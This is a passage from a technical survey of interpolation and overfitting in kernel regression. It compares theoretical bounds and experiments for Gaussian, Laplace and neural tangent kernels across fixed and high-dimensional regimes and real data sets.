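Adding a ridge can only reduce the noise error, so a lower bound for a small ridge also applies without one. Concentration arguments work for ridges down to nearly n^(−α), where the effective dimension is almost n and the noise error is almost of order σ². The paper states that this doesn't prove the excess error stays above a constant. An error that falls like 1/log n, for instance, would satisfy the bound for every ε.

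Yang's lower bound is the same n^(−ε) for the mean-square error, but it grows with n in stronger norms. So even if the interpolant's values converged slowly to the true function, its finer detail would not.

### The Gaussian kernel on an even grid

These results for random inputs concern power-law decay and don't cover the Gaussian kernel. Beaglehole, Belkin and Pandit (2022), in *On the Inconsistency of Kernel Ridgeless Regression in Fixed Dimensions*, cover it for inputs on an evenly spaced grid on a circle or higher-dimensional torus. They prove that for the Gaussian, Laplace and Cauchy kernels, no choice of width makes the excess error tend to zero if the true function is nonzero and reasonably smooth. Noise causes the error when the kernel is wider than the grid spacing, and when it is narrower, no combination of the n kernel functions comes close to the true function.

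Their expression for the noise error on the circle is exact. As with clean labels on a grid, the interpolant divides any noise that looks like frequency i among the waves of frequency i, i ± n, i ± 2n and so on, in proportion to their eigenvalues. The noise error is therefore σ² times the average, over the n values of i, of

(sum of squared eigenvalues) / (sum of eigenvalues)²

where both sums run over the waves that coincide with frequency i. For the Laplace kernel this average tends to 2/3, in agreement with joining the dots. For a Gaussian kernel of fixed width, one eigenvalue dominates nearly every sum, so the average tends to 1 and the test error to 2σ².

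On a grid, the Gaussian kernel is tempered. The ratio can't exceed 1 there for any kernel, because the sum of squares of positive numbers is never larger than the square of their sum. An even grid rules out catastrophic overfitting from noise, so the theorem can't be used to test whether the Gaussian kernel is catastrophic. With 41 points on the circle and w = 1, the formula for random inputs predicts a test error of about 65σ², compared with about 2σ² on the grid. Random inputs leave some points very close together and others far apart, and a function fitted with a smooth kernel has to swing widely to match opposite labels at close neighbours.

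### Upper bounds and close pairs

A constant lower bound is consistent with both tempered and catastrophic overfitting. To distinguish them, we need either a growing lower bound or an upper bound.

Barzilai and Shamir (2023), in *Generalization in Kernel Regression Under Realistic Assumptions*, prove what they believe is the first rigorous upper bound for interpolating noisy labels with general kernels in fixed dimension. If the eigenvalues are proportional to i^(−α), the noise error is at most of order

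σ² n^(2(α−1))

up to logarithmic factors. For the Laplace kernel and the ReLU NTK on a sphere of dimension m, this is σ² n^(2/m). The part of the error that comes from the true function tends to zero if that function is smooth enough. Barzilai and Shamir call this "nearly tempered", which is a fair description only in high dimension. With a million labels, n^(2/m) is about 22 for m = 9 but a million for m = 2. The bound does rule out near-exponential growth.

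The formula predicts a constant, and the difference comes from the tail of small eigenvalues, which acts as a built-in ridge but works well only if the tail matrix is close to a multiple of the identity. Barzilai and Shamir measure how close it is by the ratio of its largest eigenvalue to its smallest. With Gaussian features, this ratio would stay bounded for a suitable cut-off. For real kernels, they can only show that it is at most about n^(α−1), and the noise bound contains the square of this ratio.

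The ratio can be this large because some inputs are very close together. Among n random points on a sphere of dimension m, the closest two are typically about n^(−2/m) apart. For a kernel with a kink, the kernel value for this pair differs from 1 by an amount proportional to their distance, so the smallest eigenvalue of Kₙ is at most of order n^(−2/m). With independent features, it would be of order nλₙ, or n^(−1/m). The actual eigenvalue is therefore smaller by a factor of at least n^(1/m), which equals n^(α−1).

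But a tiny eigenvalue need not make the test error large. On a line, two close points with different labels make the Laplace interpolant steep only between those points. Barzilai and Shamir's upper bound for m = 1 is of order σ²n², while the true limit is 2σ²/3. In an experiment by Cheng and colleagues with normally distributed inputs on a line, the smallest eigenvalue of the Laplace kernel matrix fell well below its predicted size, yet the test error stayed bounded. The upper bound is therefore probably far too pessimistic for this kernel in low dimension.

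Cheng and colleagues' theorem is the only one here that puts power-law and exponential decay in different regimes. It assumes independent sub-Gaussian features, but the eigenfunctions of real kernels depend on each other, and many take extreme values too often to be sub-Gaussian. Barzilai and Shamir point out that the third moments of some harmonics on the ordinary sphere grow without limit as the degree rises. For a Gaussian kernel with normally distributed inputs, they show that every moment from the third upwards grows exponentially with the index i.

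When Cheng and colleagues allow dependent features, their lower bound on the smallest eigenvalue becomes Pnλₙ, where P is a random number that may shrink to zero, so their argument no longer shows that the error is bounded. None of these results proves that the Gaussian kernel is catastrophic for random inputs. The support for that claim comes from the formula, the theorem for independent features and the experiments of Mallinar and colleagues on low-dimensional spheres.

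### A neural tangent kernel whose error grew

Cheng and colleagues also report a possible counterexample to the rule that power-law decay makes overfitting tempered. They interpolated data with two kernels on what they call "the unit 2-disk". The Laplace kernel's error levelled off as n grew, but the error of the two-layer ReLU NTK without biases kept rising. They attribute the rise to dependent features. However, the Laplace kernel's eigenfunctions on a disc are also dependent, so dependence alone can't explain why only the NTK's error kept rising. Cheng and colleagues list the difference between the two kernels as an open question.

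The domain better explains the growing error. A disc normally includes its interior, but the paper uses the formula u κ₀(u) + κ₁(u), with u = xᵀz, which gives the NTK only for inputs of length 1. For an input inside the disc, xᵀx is below 1, where κ₀ and κ₁ are smooth, so the kernel has no kink where its inputs coincide. A rough calculation for uniform data suggests that the eigenvalues still follow a power law, about i^(−4), but only because of the rim. The waves of frequency k that produce this power law are concentrated within a distance of about 1/k² of the edge, where a random sample has few points. For most of the sample, the kernel therefore behaves like a smooth one, so a growing error is to be expected.

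Suppose instead that the experiment used the correct NTK for inputs of any length. As Barzilai and Shamir note, this kernel is the one for unit-length inputs multiplied by |x||z|. Every function in its native space therefore satisfies f(tx) = t f(x) for t > 0, just like a ReLU network without biases. To fit a noise value ε at a distance r from the centre, the function has to reach ε/r at the rim in the same direction. Over n uniform points in the disc, the average of 1/r² grows like ln n. If the interpolant joins the dots around the circle, the noise error is about

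(σ²/3) ln n

or 2.3σ² for a thousand points. The eigenvalues of this kernel fall as i^(−2), for which the formula predicts a bounded error, so this would be a genuine counterexample. It doesn't contradict the upper bound of Barzilai and Shamir, which requires the tail of the kernel to have a similar size at every input. Here the kernel vanishes at the centre.

The missing odd frequencies are a third possible reason for the error to grow. Without biases, the kernel can represent only a linear function plus an even one, so labels at opposite inputs constrain each other. If inputs have length 1, we can fold the circle so that opposite points coincide. After we subtract the linear part, the interpolant connects neighbouring data points on the folded circle with straight lines. Folding shortens the gaps between points, but the noise variance of a straight line doesn't depend on the gap. Any part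 of the true function that the kernel can't represent acts like additional noise of bounded size, so the missing frequencies raise the error only by a bounded amount.

Input length is thus the most plausible cause. Repeating the experiment on the circle, or on the disc with biases, would test this. The same problem may affect an experiment by Barzilai and Shamir, who drew inputs uniformly from the filled unit disc and used pure noise as labels. They used the kernel for training only the last layer of a three-layer ReLU network, and the median error over 100 runs appeared to grow without limit. They reported medians because some runs gave extreme values, which noisy labels near the centre would produce if the network had no biases.

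### Making interpolation harmless with spikes

The lower bounds apply to interpolants whose norm is close to the minimum under an ordinary kernel. Haas and colleagues escape them by changing the kernel, and so the norm. They add a narrow spike of height ρ and width γ to a standard kernel K:

K(x, z) + ρ exp(−|x − z|/γ)

The second term can also be a narrow Gaussian or another narrow kernel. If γ is much smaller than the distance between any two training points, the spikes barely overlap, and the new kernel matrix is almost Kₙ + ρI. At a new input away from the training points, the spikes contribute almost nothing. The prediction there is

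f(x) ≈ v(x)ᵀ (Kₙ + ρI)⁻¹ y

which is ridge regression with the original kernel. At each training point, the spike makes up exactly the difference between the ridge prediction and the label. Mallinar and colleagues' example with an infinitely thin spike works in the same way, but here the interpolant is continuous.

Haas and colleagues prove that the excess error tends to zero in any fixed dimension if ρ changes with n at a suitable rate and γ shrinks slightly faster than n^(−2/d), the typical distance between the closest two of n random points. If the true function has r derivatives and K is smoother than that, the interpolant can reach an error of order n^(−2r/(2r+d)), up to a factor of log² n. A well-chosen ridge gives the same rate, so interpolating with the right kernel neither improves nor worsens it.

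A narrow spike in the kernel adds a long tail of eigenvalues that is almost flat up to a frequency of about 1/γ, so the tail acts as a good built-in ridge. But this doesn't give a fixed kernel that overfits benignly, because the spike has to become narrower as the sample grows.

The construction also shows that little can be inferred about generalisation from the native space alone. For every n, adding a narrow Laplace kernel to an ordinary one changes the norm but not the native space, yet the excess error tends to zero instead of staying above a constant. Haas and colleagues therefore consider it too simple to conclude, as Bietti and Bach do, that depth makes no difference in the kernel regime because it leaves the native space unchanged.

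Beaglehole and colleagues had the same idea independently. They took the Laplace kernel on the circle and added a copy of it that was 50 times narrower. The resulting interpolant looked much like the ridge solution apart from its spikes, but they gave no theorem about it.

### Spikes in the activation function

Wide networks can reproduce this effect. A 2022 theorem by James Simon and colleagues shows how to find an activation function for a given kernel on the sphere. If the kernel is a power series Σᵢ bᵢuⁱ in u = xᵀz with non-negative coefficients, it is the NTK of a two-layer network without biases whose activation function is

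Σᵢ ± √(bᵢ/(i + 1)) hᵢ(a)

where the hᵢ are Hermite polynomials, scaled to have mean square 1 under the standard normal distribution. Each sign is a free choice. For a narrow Gaussian spike of width w, the coefficients bᵢ are largest near i = 2/w². If the signs change after every second term, Haas and colleagues find that the sum is close to a fast, shallow wave,

w sin(√2 a/w + π/4)

As w shrinks, the height of this wave goes to zero but its slope doesn't, because the frequency rises at the same rate as the height falls. The NTK depends on the slope through the derivatives with respect to the hidden weights. The slopes at two inputs further apart than about w are nearly unrelated, so their products average to nearly zero over the hidden units. The spike appears because the slopes agree when the two inputs are the same. Multiplying the wave by √ρ and adding it to the original activation function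 gives a spike of height ρ.

Haas and colleagues tested this on 15 random points on the unit circle, with the first coordinate as the true function and normal noise of variance 0.25. They trained two two-layer networks with 20,000 hidden units each, one using the ReLU activation and the other using the ReLU plus a wave of height 0.014 and frequency 100. As training continued, the ReLU network's test error rose well above the best possible value. The modified network soon fitted all the labels, and its test error stayed close to the best possible.

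The trained network also separates signal from noise. When Haas and colleagues removed the wave from the activation function but kept the learned weights, the ReLU part alone gave a smooth curve near the true function. The wave part produced the spikes at the training points and was close to zero between them.

The experiment is small, and the network was so wide that it stayed near the kernel regime. Other heights and frequencies performed worse, and Haas and colleagues leave open how to choose them for more complex architectures and data. Later, *Benign Overfitting with Quantum Kernels* used the same approach to construct quantum kernels, and *Benign Overfitting of Two-Layer ReLU Networks in Fixed Dimension through Localized Initialization* (2025) kept the ReLU and changed the initial weights.

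## Do high dimension and a changing kernel width rescue interpolation?

The impossibility results for interpolation assume that the number of samples n grows while the number of input coordinates d stays fixed. Many data sets have hundreds of coordinates and only a few thousand labels, so a theory in which d and n grow together may describe them better. When both grow, interpolating noise can become harmless, and whether it does depends little on how fast the eigenvalues eventually decay.

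### How most of the kernel turns into a ridge

Take two independent random inputs on the unit sphere in d dimensions. The cosine t of the angle between them is typically about 1/√d in size, so in high dimension almost all pairs of inputs are nearly at right angles. The Gaussian kernel with w = 1 equals e^(−2)e^(2t), or

K = 0.14 + 0.27t + 0.27t² + 0.18t³ + …

The coefficients add up to 1. In high dimension, each one is approximately the share of the eigenvalue total that belongs to its degree (0, 1, 2 and so on).

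If n is well below d², the terms from t² onwards form the tail that acts as a built-in ridge. On the diagonal of the kernel matrix t = 1, so these terms add up to 0.59. Off the diagonal they have a small average, which we can move into the constant term, and the remainder changes the matrix's eigenvalues by only about √n/d. The kernel matrix is therefore close to the sum of a constant part, a linear part and 0.59 times the identity.

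Noureddine El Karoui proved this approximation in 2010 for n of order d. Misiakiewicz (2022), in *Spectrum of inner-product kernel matrices in the polynomial regime and multiple descent*, describes the general pattern for uniform inputs on a sphere. When n lies between d^p and d^(p+1), the terms up to degree p form a polynomial kernel and the higher-degree terms act as a ridge. *A general technique for approximating high-dimensional empirical kernel matrices* (2025) continues the work on such approximations.

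The other kernels split in the same way. The last column below applies the overfitting formula to 1,000 labels in 100 dimensions:

| Kernel | Constant part | Linear part | Rest, acting as a ridge | Overfitting coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian (w = 1) | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.59 | 1.11 |
| Laplace (c = 1) | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.58 | 1.06 |
| Two-layer ReLU NTK with biases, rescaled | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.29 | 1.15 |

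The Gaussian kernel falls between two kernels with power-law decay. Only the low-degree shares and the total of the rest matter here. It makes almost no difference whether the rest is concentrated in degrees 2 to 6 or trails off over thousands of degrees, because there are too few labels to resolve any of it.

### What the kernel can still learn

In the same example, the Gaussian interpolant captures 82% of a linear target, 8% of a quadratic one and 0.2% of a cubic one. Behrooz Ghorbani and colleagues proved the limiting version of this pattern for inputs drawn uniformly from spheres. If n grows as d raised to a power strictly between p and p + 1, kernel regression fits only the part of the target of degree up to p.

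Donhauser, Wu and Yang (2021), in *How rotational invariance of common kernels prevents generalization in high dimensions*, show that this barrier extends beyond uniform data. They replace d with an effective dimension, d_eff, which is the total variance of the inputs divided by the largest variance in any single direction. For inputs rescaled to a common length, the kernel can then learn at most a polynomial of degree 2 log n/log d_eff. This is twice the degree in Ghorbani's result, and they don't think their bound is tight. The bound holds with or without a ridge, even with clean labels. It covers the Gaussian kernel, the Laplace kernel and the NTK of a fully connected ReLU network of any depth, so changing the eigenvalue decay doesn't help. All these kernels stay the same when all the inputs are rotated together, so they treat every direction alike. In their simulations with a cubic target,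 the limiting behaviour already appeared at about d = 50 and n = 2,000.

### Liang and Rakhlin's theorem

The best-known positive result is older than most of this theory. Liang and Rakhlin (2018), in *Just Interpolate*, consider kernels of the form h(xᵀz/d) with h smooth and not linear, and they let d and n grow in proportion. They assume that the inputs are linear combinations of d independent, identically distributed variables without heavy tails, and that the true function has bounded native-space norm. The built-in ridge is then

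h(v) − h(0) − v h′(0)

where v is the average variance of an input coordinate. This is the gap between h and its tangent line at zero, so it comes from the curvature of the kernel, and a linear kernel has none.

Liang and Rakhlin's bound on the excess error has one term for noise and one for the part of the target that is lost. The built-in ridge lowers the first and raises the second, and both are small only for some input distributions. For example, if n exceeds d, a fraction ε of the coordinates have variance 1 and the rest are constant, both terms are at most of order ε. As they point out, the noise error does not vanish if all directions have equal variance and d/n stays fixed, so high dimension alone is not enough to make interpolation generalise in their setting.

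They also tested the idea on MNIST. For each of the 45 pairs of digits, they fitted a Gaussian kernel of squared width 784, the number of pixels, to about 10,000 images. Interpolation had a lower test error than a ridge of 0.1 or 1 for every pair. When they tried a finer grid of ridges, a ridge did better than interpolation for only one pair. But MNIST has few wrong labels, so the experiment shows only that a ridge is unnecessary when there is little noise, not that fitting noise is harmless.

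Donhauser and colleagues object to assuming a bounded norm, because the native space changes as d grows. The function √d x₁ has mean square 1 on the unit sphere in every dimension, yet its squared norm under the Gaussian kernel with w = 1 is about d/0.27, or 370 for d = 100. A bound that multiplies the squared norm by a slowly shrinking factor may be too loose to be useful even for this linear function.

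### Error that rises and falls

When n grows faster than d, the harm from noise goes up and down. Liang, Rakhlin and Zhai (2019), in *On the Multiple Descent of Minimum-Norm Interpolants and Restricted Lower Isometry*, study smooth kernels and inputs with independent coordinates. For n between d^p and d^(p+1), they bound the noise error by a constant times

σ² (d^p/n + n/d^(p+1))

The first fraction is the usual error from estimating about d^p polynomial coefficients from n labels. The second measures how far the rest of the kernel matrix is from a multiple of the identity. Their sum is smallest at n = d^(p+1/2), where it is of order n^(−1/(2p+1)). In 100 dimensions the bound has valleys near 1,000 and 100,000 labels and a peak near 10,000, so adding data can make predictions worse. The valleys get shallower as p rises, which is consistent with the failure of interpolation in fixed dimension.

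An upper bound with peaks doesn't prove that the error has any. Liang and colleagues left the lower bound open, but in a simulation with 5,000 inputs and varying d, the noise error peaked where they predicted. Misiakiewicz then calculated the limiting error exactly for uniform inputs on the sphere or the corners of a cube. Let n be ψ times the number of harmonics of degree ℓ. Let ζ be the kernel's share above degree ℓ, plus any explicit ridge, divided by its share at degree ℓ. The kernel learns all lower degrees, part of degree ℓ and nothing above it. Noise adds σ²V to the error, and from the overfitting formula

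V = ½ ((ψ + ζ + 1)/√((ψ + ζ − 1)² + 4ζ) − 1)

The part of the target above degree ℓ behaves like extra noise, so a peak can appear even with clean labels. Misiakiewicz's proof covers targets with random coefficients. For a fixed target, the proof needs a property of the kernel matrix that is still unproved for ℓ ≥ 2.

Differentiating V puts the peak at ψ = 1 + ζ. (Misiakiewicz places it at ψ = 1, which is accurate when ζ is small.) Its height is ½(√(1 + 1/ζ) − 1), which gives:

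| Noise error at the peak, as a multiple of σ² | ℓ = 1 | ℓ = 2 | ℓ = 3 | ℓ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian (w = 1) | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| Laplace (c = 1) | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

The heights of the peaks depend on the decay rate. For the Gaussian kernel, the ratio of the share above degree ℓ to the share at ℓ shrinks roughly as 2/(w²ℓ), so each peak is higher than the last. For the Laplace kernel, this ratio grows roughly as 2ℓ, and the peaks flatten out. The two kernels behave alike only while n is a low power of d. Widening the Gaussian kernel also raises the peaks, and with w = 2 even the first is 0.54.

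### Two-layer networks of finite width

Montanari and Zhong (2022), in *The Interpolation Phase Transition in Neural Networks*, prove that the same thing happens in the tangent-kernel approximation to a two-layer network with a finite number q of hidden units. They train only the qd hidden weights, on inputs drawn uniformly from a sphere. Once qd exceeds n times a power of log n, the model can fit any labels with high probability. This is close to the minimum, since fitting n arbitrary labels takes at least n weights.

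They then show that the interpolating model predicts almost exactly like ridge regression on polynomials of degree p, for n between d^p and d^(p+1). The ridge is positive even though the network itself has none. For p = 1 and a penalty δ on the network's weights, the equivalent linear regression minimises

(1/d) Σᵢ (yᵢ − βᵀxᵢ)² + γ|β|²

where γ is δ plus the variance of the activation function's slope at a standard normal input, divided by the square of the slope's mean. The slope of a ReLU is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so its variance is 1/4 and its mean is 1/2. This gives γ = 1 + 4δ, and an interpolating ReLU network acts like linear regression with a ridge of exactly 1.

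One simulation used 500 dimensions, 4,000 labels, a linear target of mean square 1 and noise of variance 0.25. The network model's error closely followed that of the equivalent linear regression. For a very wide ReLU network, the formulas give an excess error of about 0.04, mostly due to noise. In another simulation, with d = 20, the error was very large when qd was close to n and fell quickly when either number increased. The theorem does not cover sample sizes of order d^p for integers p ≥ 2, where the later peaks occur.

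### Shrinking the width in fixed dimension

In fixed dimension, users normally make the Gaussian kernel narrower as data accumulate. Beaglehole and colleagues and Haas and colleagues showed in their settings that a changing width doesn't bring the excess error to zero. Medvedev, Vardi and Srebro (2024), in *Overfitting Behaviour of Gaussian Kernel Ridgeless Regression*, ask how bad the error gets. They assume uniform inputs on a sphere of dimension m, and all their results concern the error that the overfitting formula predicts, so they rest on the Gaussian-feature assumption. With G for the mean square of the true function, a predictor that always outputs zero has error σ² + G. They compare the interpolant with it:

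| Width w as n grows | Predicted test error of the interpolant |
|---|---|
| Shrinks faster than n^(−1/m) | Stays finite, but in the limit is at least σ² + G |
| Proportional to n^(−1/m) | Stays finite, but is above (1 + a)σ² + bG for some positive a and b |
| Shrinks more slowly than n^(−1/m), or stays fixed | Tends to infinity |

The threshold n^(−1/m) is the typical distance between neighbouring inputs. A Gaussian kernel has roughly w^(−m) eigenvalues of similar size before the steep fall begins. If w is far below the threshold, there are many more of these eigenvalues than labels, and they act as a ridge so strong that the interpolant is almost zero away from the training points. If w is far above the threshold, the n-th eigenvalue lies far into the steep fall, where nothing acts as a ridge. Medvedev and colleagues also state that the overfitting coefficient exceeds √n in this case. That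 claim is too strong for m ≥ 3, because for a fixed width the formula gives growth of about n^(1/m), up to a logarithm, although the error still tends to infinity.

At the threshold, the interpolant is worse than predicting zero whenever σ² exceeds (1 − b)G/a. Medvedev and colleagues leave open whether it can be better when the noise is weak, but the formula suggests that it can. On the circle, with a width of 0.9 times the average gap between inputs and a slowly varying target, the formula gives an error of about 4σ² + 0.03G. This is less than the error of predicting zero, σ² + G, if σ² is below about a third of G. Their experiment at the threshold used noise of variance 10,000 and a target with G = 100, so it tested only strong noise.

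### How fast must the dimension grow?

With a fixed width and growing dimension, everything depends on where n falls between two counts. Let L be the number of harmonics in all the complete degrees that fit below n, and let U be the number after adding one more degree. Medvedev and colleagues prove that the noise contributes at most

σ² / ((1 − L/n)(1 − n/U))

to the predicted test error. Overfitting is therefore benign if n is much larger than L and much smaller than U, provided that the target is simple enough. They draw these conclusions:

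| Growth of d | Kernels on the sphere | Overfitting |
|---|---|---|
| n = d^α, α not a whole number | Those whose eigenvalues don't fall too fast | Benign |
| n = d^α, α a whole number | Same | Tempered |
| d = 2^√(log₂ n) | Gaussian of fixed width | Benign |
| d = log₂ n | Those whose eigenvalues aren't too small, including the Gaussian | Not benign |

The third row gives the first example of benign overfitting with a Gaussian kernel in which d grows more slowly than every power of n. It also allows targets of ever higher degree, whereas n = d^α limits the target to a fixed degree. The last row rules out benign overfitting but leaves open whether the error stays finite, so these results don't locate a growth rate at which overfitting stops being catastrophic.

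There may be no such rate. The proof of the third row uses a particular sequence of pairs, including d = 16 with n = 65,536 and d = 256 with n = 2^64, which falls in the valleys in the limit. But when d grows this slowly, the degree ℓ that n reaches keeps rising, and the Gaussian kernel's peaks grow roughly as √ℓ. Another sequence with nearly the same growth could fall on the peaks and have an error that tends to infinity. Even the favourable sequence converges slowly. The paper's limit is correct, but its explicit bound fails at d = 16 and n = 65,536. The bound puts the noise contribution below 1.2σ², while solving the formula with w = 1 gives 2.2σ², because n is only slightly below the 69,768 harmonics of degree up to 6.

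### Which regime fits ordinary data?

Data sets have a fixed size and a fixed dimension, so strictly speaking neither limit applies to them. The overfitting coefficient can still show which one is closer. For the Gaussian kernel with w = 1, 60,000 labels and uniform inputs on a sphere, it is:

| Dimension d | 784 | 50 | 16 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overfitting coefficient | 1.05 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 13 |

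For the Laplace kernel and the ReLU NTK, the large-sample value 1 + 1/m is at most 1.2 in all four dimensions.

Fixed-dimension theory therefore applies well to a table with half a dozen numerical columns and tens of thousands of rows, and interpolating noisy labels there with a smooth kernel is a bad idea. Small data sets with many columns are the opposite case. Donhauser and colleagues predicted sale prices for 372 housing projects from 107 features. With most of the features included, the Laplace interpolant and a tuned ridge estimator had nearly the same test error, even after the researchers added noise to the prices. Selecting fewer features reduced the error of both, which suggests that the part of the target the two methods failed to learn added more error than the noise did.

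It is harder to tell which regime images belong to. MNIST has 784 pixels and 60,000 training images, so n is about d^1.65, which would put it in the high-dimensional regime, but the pixel count must overstate the dimension. With uniform inputs in 784 dimensions, a Gaussian kernel would learn only the linear part of the target and about 8% of the quadratic part, yet kernels classify more than 98% of MNIST digits correctly, well above what linear classifiers reach. The effective dimension of Donhauser and colleagues is also much smaller than the pixel count. It is at most 10 if one direction carries a tenth of the variance. The growing-dimension theorems also don't cover images that lie near a curved surface of low dimension m.

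If m is somewhere between 10 and 50, image datasets of ordinary size fall between the two regimes. Fitting label noise with a Gaussian kernel should then raise test error by a noticeable but limited amount, and by more than fitting it with a Laplace kernel would. Mallinar and colleagues saw this when they corrupted MNIST labels.

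## Do real data and trained networks behave as the kernel theory says?

In 2018, before most of this theory existed, Belkin and colleagues interpolated several real data sets with Gaussian and Laplace kernels. The two kernels had similar test errors, even after the researchers corrupted some of the labels. This seems to contradict the theory, in which the Laplace kernel is tempered and the Gaussian kernel is catastrophic, but the size and shape of real data sets explain most of the conflict. Trained neural networks are harder to fit into the theory because their kernels change during training.

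### Interpolating classifiers on six data sets

Belkin and colleagues used three image collections (MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, with colour images converted to greyscale), two speech data sets (TIMIT and HINT-S) and the 20 Newsgroups text collection. They chose each kernel's width by cross-validation on a small subsample. They solved the interpolation equations directly and, separately, ran the accelerated gradient method EigenPro for up to 20 epochs. The table gives the percentage of test examples each classifier misclassified. For EigenPro it shows the lowest error at any recorded epoch, a choice that favours early stopping.

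| Data set | Gaussian, direct | Gaussian, best epoch | Laplace, direct | Laplace, best epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.24 | 1.21 | 1.57 | 1.57 |
| CIFAR-10 | 51.56 | 50.74 | 48.75 | 48.79 |
| SVHN (20,000 examples) | 24.30 | 23.82 | 23.54 | 23.47 |
| TIMIT (50,000 examples) | 36.61 | 36.56 | 36.51 | 36.50 |
| HINT-S (20,000 examples) | 13.67 | 13.10 | 12.65 | 12.67 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 38.75 | 36.15 | 33.95 | 34.20 |

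Early stopping never helps the Laplace kernel by more than 0.1 percentage points. It helps the Gaussian kernel a little on every data set, and by 2.6 points on 20 Newsgroups.

These labels contain an unknown amount of noise, so Belkin and colleagues also added some. On MNIST they replaced 10% of the labels with random ones. A random label is still correct one time in ten, so even a perfect classifier would disagree with 9% of the noisy test labels. If fitting the noise did no harm, a classifier's error would be 9% plus nine-tenths of its error without added noise. Comparing this figure with the measured error shows how much harm the noise did:

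| Training images | Gaussian, measured | Gaussian, if noise were harmless | Laplace, measured | Laplace, if noise were harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 21.0% | 17.4% | 21.1% | 19.1% |
| 3,000 | 14.0% | 12.7% | 13.9% | 13.4% |
| 7,500 | 13.0% | 11.4% | 12.4% | 12.0% |
| 15,000 | 12.2% | 10.9% | 11.4% | 11.2% |

With 15,000 images, the Gaussian kernel loses about 1.3 points by fitting the noise, and the Laplace kernel loses about 0.3. The Gaussian kernel does better than the Laplace kernel on the original labels but worse on the noisy ones. So the theory predicts the ranking correctly, but the Gaussian kernel's loss shows no sign of growing with n. In the same test, copying the label of the nearest training image loses about 8 points.

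Belkin and colleagues saw the same mild effect on synthetic 50-dimensional data with two overlapping classes, where even the best possible classifier is wrong 15.9% of the time. The interpolating Gaussian classifier stayed within 5% of that optimum, with or without added label noise. On this data set and on MNIST, interpolating classifiers still performed well above chance when 80% of the labels were corrupted.

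### Why the Gaussian kernel did not fail

"Catastrophic" describes the limit as n goes to infinity, and high-dimensional data sets of ordinary size are far from that limit. For example, with 60,000 labels in 16 dimensions, the Gaussian kernel's overfitting coefficient is only about 2.

Classification error also reflects only part of the effect of overfitting. Suppose the labels are 1 or −1 and 5% of them are wrong. The best prediction is then 0.9 or −0.9, and the noise variance is 0.19. An overfitting coefficient of 2 doubles the squared error by adding scatter with a variance of 0.19 to the predictions. If this scatter were normally distributed, it would change the sign of only about 2% of the predictions. With a coefficient of 5, it would change about 15%.

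In Belkin and colleagues' experiments, the gap between the kernels was larger in squared error than in classification error on some data sets. On 20 Newsgroups, the Gaussian interpolant's squared error was 63% higher than the Laplace interpolant's, but its classification error was only 14% higher. On HINT-S its squared error was 19% higher, and on TIMIT there was no difference in squared error.

The direct solutions fit the noisy training data almost exactly. Rounding error could in principle have helped the Gaussian kernel generalise by acting as a small ridge, but a ridge large enough to help would have left a visible training error. The largest squared training error was 5.5 × 10⁻⁷, for the Gaussian kernel on HINT-S, where the test error was 7.26. Numerical precision limited the experiment in another way, since Belkin and colleagues used subsamples partly because direct solutions on larger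 sets were unstable.

Incomplete training explains more. After 20 epochs of EigenPro, the Gaussian kernel's squared training error on HINT-S was still 0.78, and its test error was 6.61. On 20 Newsgroups, going from 20 epochs to the exact solution raised its squared test error from 0.69 to 0.96. Going to the exact solution changed neither test error for the Laplace kernel.

### Comparisons of tuned kernels

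Sanjeev Arora and colleagues found that the NTK beat the Gaussian kernel on 90 data sets from the UCI repository, a public collection of mostly tabular data. Each data set has fewer than 5,000 examples. They recommended the NTK as a standard tool. Geifman and colleagues later compared the kernels on the same data sets, adding the Laplace kernel and the family exp(−c|x − z|^γ), which contains both the Laplace and the Gaussian kernel.

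They also built "homogeneous" versions of these kernels, which depend on the angle between the inputs and multiply the result by the inputs' lengths, as the NTK of a network without biases does. Average accuracies over the 90 data sets were:

| Method | Standard version | Homogeneous version |
|---|---|---|
| exp(−c\|x − z\|^γ), γ tuned | 81.80% | 82.25% |
| Laplace | 81.12% | 81.74% |
| Gaussian | 81.03% | 81.46% |
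| NTK | – | 81.95% |
| Random forest | 81.56% | – |
| Neural network | 81.02% | – |

The homogeneous Laplace kernel's average accuracy is within 0.2 points of the NTK's, and the two have similar accuracies on each data set. Making a kernel homogeneous raises its average accuracy by 0.4 to 0.6 points, while replacing the Gaussian kernel with the Laplace kernel adds only 0.1 to 0.3. These differences are small, and tuning may account for some of them, since the researchers tried 105 settings for the NTK and for the γ family but only 70 for the Laplace kernel.

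Results on large data sets are just as close. On SUSY, a particle-physics data set with five million examples, the NTK and the homogeneous Laplace and Gaussian kernels all score between 87.67 and 87.69 on a ranking measure whose maximum is 100. On HIGGS, with 11 million examples, they score between 81.97 and 82.09. A deep network scores 88.5 on HIGGS, more than 6 points above the best kernel, while the kernels differ from each other by at most 0.12.

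The kernel's architecture also matters more than its decay rate. Geifman and colleagues applied the kernels repeatedly to small image patches, imitating a convolutional network. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 66.8% with the Gaussian kernel, 65.2% with the Laplace kernel and 66.4% with the convolutional NTK. Belkin and colleagues' plain kernels classified only about half of the images correctly, although those images were in greyscale.

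The researchers tuned each method, so these comparisons provide little evidence of how much harm interpolating noise does. They fit the theory of ridge regression, in which a well-chosen ridge removes most of the difference between kernels.

### What real data do to the spectrum

Real data vary much more in some directions than in others, and this changes a kernel's eigenvalues. In *Predicting Kernel Regression Learning Curves from Only Raw Data Statistics*, Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2026) propose an approximate formula for these eigenvalues. It needs only the covariance matrix of the inputs and applies to kernels whose values don't change when all inputs are rotated together.

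The eigenvectors of the covariance matrix are the principal directions of the data. Let γᵢ be the variance along direction i, and let uᵢ be the input's coordinate in that direction, rescaled to have variance 1. On a sphere whose radius is the typical length of an input, the kernel has a power series

K(x, z) = Σ (c_ℓ/ℓ!) (xᵀz)^ℓ, with ℓ = 0, 1, 2, …

The proposed eigenfunctions are products of Hermite polynomials, h_(p₁)(u₁) h_(p₂)(u₂)…, one product for every choice of degrees p₁, p₂, and so on. If the degrees add up to ℓ, the eigenvalue is

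c_ℓ γ₁^(p₁) γ₂^(p₂) …

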